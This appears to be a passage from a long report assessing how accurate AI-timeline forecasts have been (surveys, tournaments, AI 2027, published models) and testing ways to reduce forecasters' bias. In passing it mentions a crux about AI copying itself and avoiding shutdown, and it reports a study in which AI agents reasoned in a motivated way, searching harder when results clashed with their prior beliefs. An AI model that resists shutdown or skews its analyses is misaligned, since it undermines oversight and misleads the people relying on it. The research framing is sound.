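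A forecaster's score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That volunteer therefore counted half of the forecast as correct, even though its only surprising part had failed.

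Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. When 34 volunteers rated his predictions for 2019 from the same book, about half of their ratings were plainly "false". Another reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. A hope of living longer should affect predictions about biology most, so the overestimate there fits wishful thinking, but it also fits the usual slowness of medical research.

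The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, also scores his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a set of dated predictions and promised to review them every year for 32 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explained that he meant them to slow down other people's expectations and counter "irrational exuberance". He is unusually open about wanting to move opinion in one direction. That aim is a good reason for someone else to check his scoring, though it isn't evidence that his dates are wrong.

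### Researchers and superforecasters

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach dozens of milestones. Their forecasts had held up very well by 2023. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one result had fallen outside their 90% ranges. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. A second survey in 2022 made this record look less impressive, because researchers predicted that AI was still several years away from some things it could arguably already do.

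Forecasts of AI benchmark scores, by contrast, were too low. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast these scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with superforecasters furthest off. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters were still too low. Expert forecasters tend to do badly without quick feedback, so annual results may have helped the researchers, though evidently not everyone.

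The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. On four of them, participants had given probabilities to the AI results that later occurred:

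| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer every time, although they too thought each result unlikely. AI progress did not slow down after the gold medal. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad.

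How strongly the four results favour the experts depends on whether they count as separate successes. The experts gave them probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvements in language models helped to produce all four, and if they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

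Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Someone who has learned to expect little change will usually be right on such questions but will underestimate AI progress, even without wanting it to be slow.

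### Whether experts expect too much of their own field

The tournament also covered green technology, where the more optimistic forecasters were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

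In all six cases, domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did. The experts were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI this tendency happened to make their forecasts more accurate. Either a selection effect or a wish to see their own work succeed would produce this pattern.

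The evidence for a general lean is weak, though. Four of the six cases are closely related AI results, and the other two are climate technologies. Hydrogen prices also depend on subsidies, electricity prices and factory construction, which affect a language model's test score much less.

Experts also expected slow progress in some areas. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares participants' forecasts of spending on AI training with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4–11% a year and experts by 5.7–19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34–91.4%. The experts included many people from outside AI because few AI specialists had answered these questions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model came much closer on spending, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, though it badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

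A better test would compare experts with superforecasters in twenty or thirty fields, chosen before anyone knew which had advanced quickly. If the experts were too optimistic in most of them, it would make sense to move an AI expert's date later by a typical amount. Two fields are too few to estimate that amount.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too fast. Some of the comparisons were:

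| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
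| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd explains many of these misses without mentioning motives. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate that when scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

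The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years earlier than the median forecast. A researcher who answered 2054 and thought the yearly chance was constant would have put the probability of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave it 7% by the end of 2027.

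Few people had expected it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such advances in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues had cited another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, as an example where nobody could predict when the problem would be solved, because it would need new insight. The surveyed researchers had careers in AI, so if hope affected their answers, something else had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

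Todd has a stake in this comparison. He founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics said he had believed company hype, which gave him a reason to conclude that the companies' claims contained little of it. He openly reports his own wrong forecasts, but most of them underestimated how fast AI would progress, so they support his main point.

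He also chose which forecasts to discuss. Mathematics, coding and revenue are all areas where AI advanced quickly. He does include AI's effects on economic output and employment, where he and most other forecasters correctly expected little change by now. A different selection might have included more forecasts of change that did not happen.

Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025 is a useful check because the organisers chose the questions in advance. The 421 forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals who expected advanced AI early. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, whereas Todd later predicted 32% for the end of 2026. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%) and overestimated it on a coding test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%).

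The forecasters were further off about AI's effects on the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Most of the forecasters were worried about AI, and they may have overestimated how many other people shared their concern.

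In the same survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates. But the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So if hope or dread had distorted the early group's AGI dates, it did not make them noticeably worse at forecasting one year ahead.

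### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, gives a much worse impression of forecasters' accuracy. By August 2026 it listed five forecasts as settled, and only the one about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true. The four misses were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's earlier forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.

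Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. If AI starts writing 90% of code a year later than Amodei forecast, the scorecard counts his forecast as a miss, just as it would if AI never did. Todd's method gives credit for being nearly right, which is more useful to someone planning for AI but harder to apply consistently. The scorecard also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people usually say.

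Leaders also differ from each other. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". A forecast that is pushed back a year whenever it fails deserves less trust than one that was a few months early. The choice of period matters too, because some employees of AI companies had earlier predicted AGI for dates between 2020 and 2025. The leaders did well in Todd's comparison, but it covers a period when AI progress sped up, which favoured anyone who habitually expected fast progress.

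### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a list of forecasts, but it includes many numbers that people could check. In February 2026 its authors compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. They expressed the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% would mean events were on schedule and 50% would mean everything was taking twice as long.

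AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, changes that the scenario spread over 13 months would take 20 months. The best score on one coding test reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

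The total depends on some debatable choices. The authors averaged over categories because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of the 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks was on schedule when compared with a central run of their original model, but at 66% of the expected pace when compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error.

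By August 2026 the estimate had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The authors' own median dates were later than the scenario's, so somewhat slower progress is roughly what they expected. They were grading their own work, but they published the individual predictions so that others could repeat the calculation.

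In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes that AI is nearly keeping up with the scenario. He compared the scenario with data on how AI performs on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41 respectively.

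A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, which would take more than two years if task length doubled every four months. That is longer than the time between the scenario's publication and Naam's article. Much of the gap therefore probably existed from the start, because real research is messier than benchmark tasks. But Naam also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. So *AI 2027* may be close to schedule on benchmarks and revenue while falling further behind on the work that its later chapters depend on.

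### From short-term accuracy to AGI dates

People forget their mistaken forecasts unless they have written them down. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, launched a public survey in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) partly for this reason. He noticed that people forget both what they once thought AI could never do and what they had expected it to solve easily by now. In his experience, many people with confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier, and wrong. This is an impression from conversations, but it applies equally to enthusiasts and sceptics.

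Ajeya Cotra's record shows that a good forecaster can still be overconfident. She came third of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. But her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, and she had to abandon it within two months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

People who forecast benchmark scores accurately may also be no better at forecasting when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, could expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks measure much less of what AGI would require than Lifland thinks they do. AI's effects on output and employment could settle that disagreement in a way that benchmark results can't, but so far those effects have been small, as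 people on both sides expected.

An accurate forecast does not show that the reasoning behind it was unbiased. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. The experts would have had the same advantage if wishful thinking had led them to the same forecasts. When progress is faster than the evidence suggested, hope and good judgement both produce high forecasts, and only a period of disappointing progress would distinguish them. Climate experts had such a period with hydrogen and carbon capture, but AI has not had one since forecasters began keeping careful records.

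The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

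More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

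## Methods for reducing the bias and how well they work

Nobody will know for years whose AGI forecasts were biased, so any correction for a personal stake has to come before the outcome is known. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested several methods for reducing bias, but mostly on politics, prices and social issues rather than AI timelines.

### What one forecaster can do

A specific instruction to consider the opposite seems to reduce bias more than a general instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found this in both experiments in *Considering the opposite*, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. When judging evidence, considering the opposite means asking whether you would have rated a study as highly if it had reached the opposite result.

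One way to reduce motivated reasoning is to check whether you are judging welcome evidence less strictly than unwelcome evidence. A researcher who hopes for early AGI and reads that a new model has set a record on a test could ask whether they would have found the test convincing if the model had failed it.

Listing counterarguments also helps against anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just heard. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value swayed experts less if they first listed arguments against it. Someone whose colleagues all say 2030 could list reasons why 2030 is wrong before choosing a date. None of these experiments involved AI, and a forecaster who strongly wants a particular date to be right might list only weak reasons against it.

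Self-affirmation is meant to reduce identity-protective cognition. Before reading unwelcome evidence, people write about something else they value, such as their family, so that being wrong threatens them less. Cohen, Aronson and Steele reported in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000) that this made people more open to evidence against their views on subjects such as capital punishment. But Lyons, Farhart and colleagues reported in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022) that several research teams had tried it on political attitudes and factual beliefs and consistently found little effect, so it would probably not help AI forecasters much.

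Using base rates means starting from how often similar things have happened, and only then considering what is special about the present case. This should limit wishful thinking, because the starting point doesn't depend on the forecaster's hopes. With AI, however, forecasters have to decide what counts as similar. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this matters. If something has not happened in *n* years of trying, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years at

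*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

People have been trying to build AI for about 70 years, which gives a 14/85, or 16%, chance of AGI by the end of 2040. Someone who counts only the 14 or so years since deep learning took off gets 14/29, or 48%. Both are base rates, and what a forecaster wants to be true could determine which one seems natural to them.

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters, taught base rates as part of a course on probability and common biases that took less than an hour. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that, over four years, the course improved Brier scores, a measure of forecast error, by 6–11% compared with an untrained group. The questions were about world politics and the course covered many kinds of error, so the gain can't be used to estimate how much wishful thinking the course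 removed. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress despite their general forecasting skill.

### Making public forecasts easier to check

A reader can't tell whether a forecaster really considered the opposite. Cotra (2026) argues similarly in *Science and speculation* that in science, personal virtue is harder to verify than adherence to norms such as registering a study's plan in advance. Several methods for reducing bias in forecasts are easier to verify because they leave a public record.

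Fixed-date questions are meant to reduce the time-preference effect, in which impatience for a reward makes people overstate the chance of an early event. A forecasting website could ask whether AGI will have arrived by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2040, instead of asking when it will arrive. The website would award the points for each question only on that question's date, even if AGI arrived in 2028.

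Hoga and Lehmann prefer this remedy because it is simple. They estimate that if forecasts of open-timing events on Metaculus had been as well calibrated as those of fixed-date events, their accuracy would have improved by more than 3.5%. This estimate comes from old forecasts, few of them about AI, rather than from a trial of the remedy. The remedy also has drawbacks. A handful of dates gives only a rough picture of a distribution, few people care much about points they will receive in 2040, and a website cannot stop the public from praising someone who is right early. Correcting forecasts afterwards instead would require knowing exactly how people distort them.

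In theory, bets reduce wishful thinking by making it expensive, but paying people to be accurate did little to reduce it in card games. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, that AI would not end the world before 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan won.

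Caplan's payment is also a loan, so the bet reveals little about Yudkowsky's actual forecast, even though its terms look like even odds of doom. If Yudkowsky could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189 by 2030, and he would gain on average from the bet if he thought the chance of doom was more than about 6%. People may also bet to protect themselves from a loss, and Hoga and Lehmann cite experiments in which this distorted the probabilities people gave. For example, an illustrator who expects AGI to destroy their income might bet on an early date as insurance, without thinking that date likely.

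Forecasters can also write down in advance what would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away a failed forecast as almost right. Valentine's checkpoint of January 2028 was an attempt at this, but it came too early to test most people's forecasts. A better condition describes the progress that should occur before the predicted date. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined Anthropic's prediction precisely enough to be proved false and described what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to remain likely.

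In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) compared events with an earlier argument that AI might progress very fast in 2025. Very fast progress could have meant that by August AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. That had not happened, although the length of tasks AI could do was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt therefore lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2028.

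The method should produce revisions like this one, but an honest revision can still make a forecast less accurate. Progress sped up in 2026, and Greenblatt's earlier forecast may prove more accurate than the revised one. Stating the size of the planned revision as well as the condition for it would help forecasters avoid giving one disappointing year too much or too little weight. No experiment has measured whether such commitments make AI timeline forecasts more accurate.

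### Published models and their parameters

A published model lets readers see which assumptions produce a date, and regular updates make it harder to abandon a forecast quietly. The AI Futures Project does both. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the group's August update give these median dates:

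| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First update | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the reasons for the first revision were measurements, such as faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete, but one was closer to an impression. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings of task length. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that brings the date forward about six months, roughly a third of the revision. The change may have been sensible, but wishful thinking could easily affect a forecast this way.

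For the August update, Lifland and colleagues also published a simpler model, which shows how much such choices matter. It starts with how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If this speed-up is 2, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1. The model assumes that the gain doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months needed = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up required − 1) / (speed-up now − 1)]

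Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. Lifland and colleagues mention other values too, and changing one estimate at a time moves the date:

| Changed estimate | Where it comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up now: 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
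| Speed-up now: 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time: 3.6 months | Growth in the staff survey's answers | November 2027 |
| Speed-up required: 32 | The group's full model | September 2028 |

Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI currently speeds up their work, while METR thought its own study underestimated the speed-up because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A modeller could still reach a preferred date using only sourced numbers. One who wanted an early date could combine the staff survey's speed-up with its doubling time and get June 2027, while one who wanted a late date could combine METR's figure with the higher requirement and get August 2029.

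Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the simple model's output before setting some of his. This safeguard is useful, but anyone who understands the formula still knows which direction a parameter will move the date, such as that a shorter doubling time means earlier AI.

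Lifland and colleagues also adjusted the model's output. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought it was too confident and cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo moved his a month earlier because AI was progressing at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which implied a slightly earlier date than the model did. He also became slightly more confident because three different setups of the model gave him similar dates. But he chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate people would be. After these adjustments, the medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The 90th percentiles were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070.

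Publication was most clearly useful in November 2026, when the model failed. From METR's report, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The group reported this and listed possible reasons for the error, but could not tell which was right. In 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date, so the group's 2026 revisions, which all moved towards earlier dates, look less like a bias. Readers can check the published record for bias and error, but nobody has shown that keeping such a record makes the forecast dates more accurate.

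### Combining forecasts

Averaging is one of the best-supported ways to improve forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' answers was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, which is like moving from the middle of a group to about the 84th percentile. The medians also seemed to do slightly better than assuming no change, but they did not beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

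Because averaging leaves a shared bias in place, adding more people soon stops helping. If *n* people make otherwise independent errors, the average of their forecasts has

mean squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

If everyone's dates are six years too early on average, with a standard deviation of ten years, one person's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 11.7 years. Averaging 25 people's dates reduces it to 6.3 years, but averaging a thousand only reduces it to 6.0, because the shared six-year error remains. The tournament's AI forecasts also had a shared error. Superforecasters and domain experts both gave low probabilities to the progress that followed, so combining their forecasts could not have produced a high one.

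A group whose members have opposing stakes might do better. If half of their forecasts were six years too early and half six years too late, the biases would cancel out. In practice nobody knows the size of each bias, and an organiser could determine the group's forecast by choosing its members.

### Asking opponents to find what divides them

Discussion might correct a bias that averaging leaves in place, because opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses that friends overlook. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an attempt to use discussion this way with 22 people in April and May 2023, though the questions were about catastrophe rather than arrival dates. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics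 were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk.

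At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussion did not cause all of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

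Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The participants also found questions that mattered to both sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it could, and the concerned would worry less if it could not. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

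The two sides started from different base rates. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought a more intelligent species often drives less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests motivated reasoning as one possible reason why extensive debate had so little effect, but it did not measure what any participant had at stake.

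The project's sceptics and concerned participants gave similar probabilities (90% and 88%) that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A debate about when AGI will arrive could therefore miss most of what such people disagree about.

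### Leaving the forecast to AI

AI forecasters have no career or pension to protect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised ones now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. But the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, as have the best humans. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it seems to have solved one by September.

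Models also expect advances in other sciences too late. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to date real advances that had become public between January 2024 and March 2026. Every model tended to predict too late, by a median of four months for LLaMA 3.3, 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. The models did best on advances in AI, but still predicted them too late. In one example, they were told in April 2026 that the best score on a test of computer use was 79.6%, and were asked when it would reach 83%. They all gave dates after May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score.

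Part of this delay could come from the same selection problem Lehmann found on Metaculus. The researchers asked only about advances that had happened by March 2026, so even an honest forecaster's dates would have looked too late. Also, the newest of the six models was GPT-5.4, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

Training can also give a model beliefs that its users don't know about. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents invented data and changed only what the numbers were supposed to describe. In one task, the agents analysed 20,000 medical records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. GLM-5.2 found that it did in every run when the exposure was alcohol, but in only 12% of runs when the same records were about COVID-19 vaccination.

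An honest analyst could also treat the two cases differently, because alcohol is a known cause of cancer. Stronger evidence of bias is that all four agents, after finding the right analysis, ran more commands when its result conflicted with their earlier beliefs. When Yang changed the data so that the right analysis showed no harm, three of the four searched longer in the alcohol version instead. Clearer instructions reduced GLM-5.2's gap between alcohol and vaccination from 88 to 54 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed little or no gap on most tasks.

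Yang did not test the method on forecasts of AI dates, but it would suit them. Researchers could give an agent the same series of test scores several times, describing it as progress in AI, in batteries or in an unnamed technology. If the agent predicted different dates for reaching the same threshold, its beliefs about AI would be influencing the forecast. Users could then decide whether to include those beliefs.

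### Adjusting someone else's forecast

Readers who suspect that a personal stake has distorted a forecast may want to correct it themselves. Suppose a forecaster who hopes to live much longer gives a median of 2036 for AGI. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that this hope has made the date three years too early. But the forecaster also has a reputation for caution, so the reader gives a 20% chance that the date is three years too late. The reader gives the remaining 30% to the date being unbiased.

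The table shows the squared error, in years, that the bias causes under each possible adjustment. Chance would add the same amount of error to every column.

| Actual bias | Chance | Keep 2036 | Move 3 years later | Move 0.9 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years early | 50% | 9 | 0 | 4.41 |
| None | 30% | 0 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 3 years late | 20% | 9 | 36 | 15.21 |
| **Expected** | | **6.3** | **9.9** | **5.49** |

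Moving the date from 2036 to 2039 is worse than leaving it alone, even though the forecast is most likely biased early. If bias instead made the forecast three years too late, the unbiased date would be 2033. Moving it to 2039 would then double the error from three years to six and quadruple the squared error.

The best adjustment is the average of the suspected biases, which here is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 years. This adjustment reduces the expected squared error by only about 13%. If the reader thought early and late biases were equally likely, the best adjustment would be zero.

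Correcting for one bias can make a forecast worse, even when the reader has identified that bias correctly. The forecaster may already have moved the date later to allow for their own hopes, or a second bias may cancel the first, a possibility that Hoga and Lehmann also raise. If hope moved a forecast three years earlier and fear of sounding foolish moved it three years later, the resulting date of 2036 would be unbiased, and a reader who corrected only for hope would introduce a three-year error.
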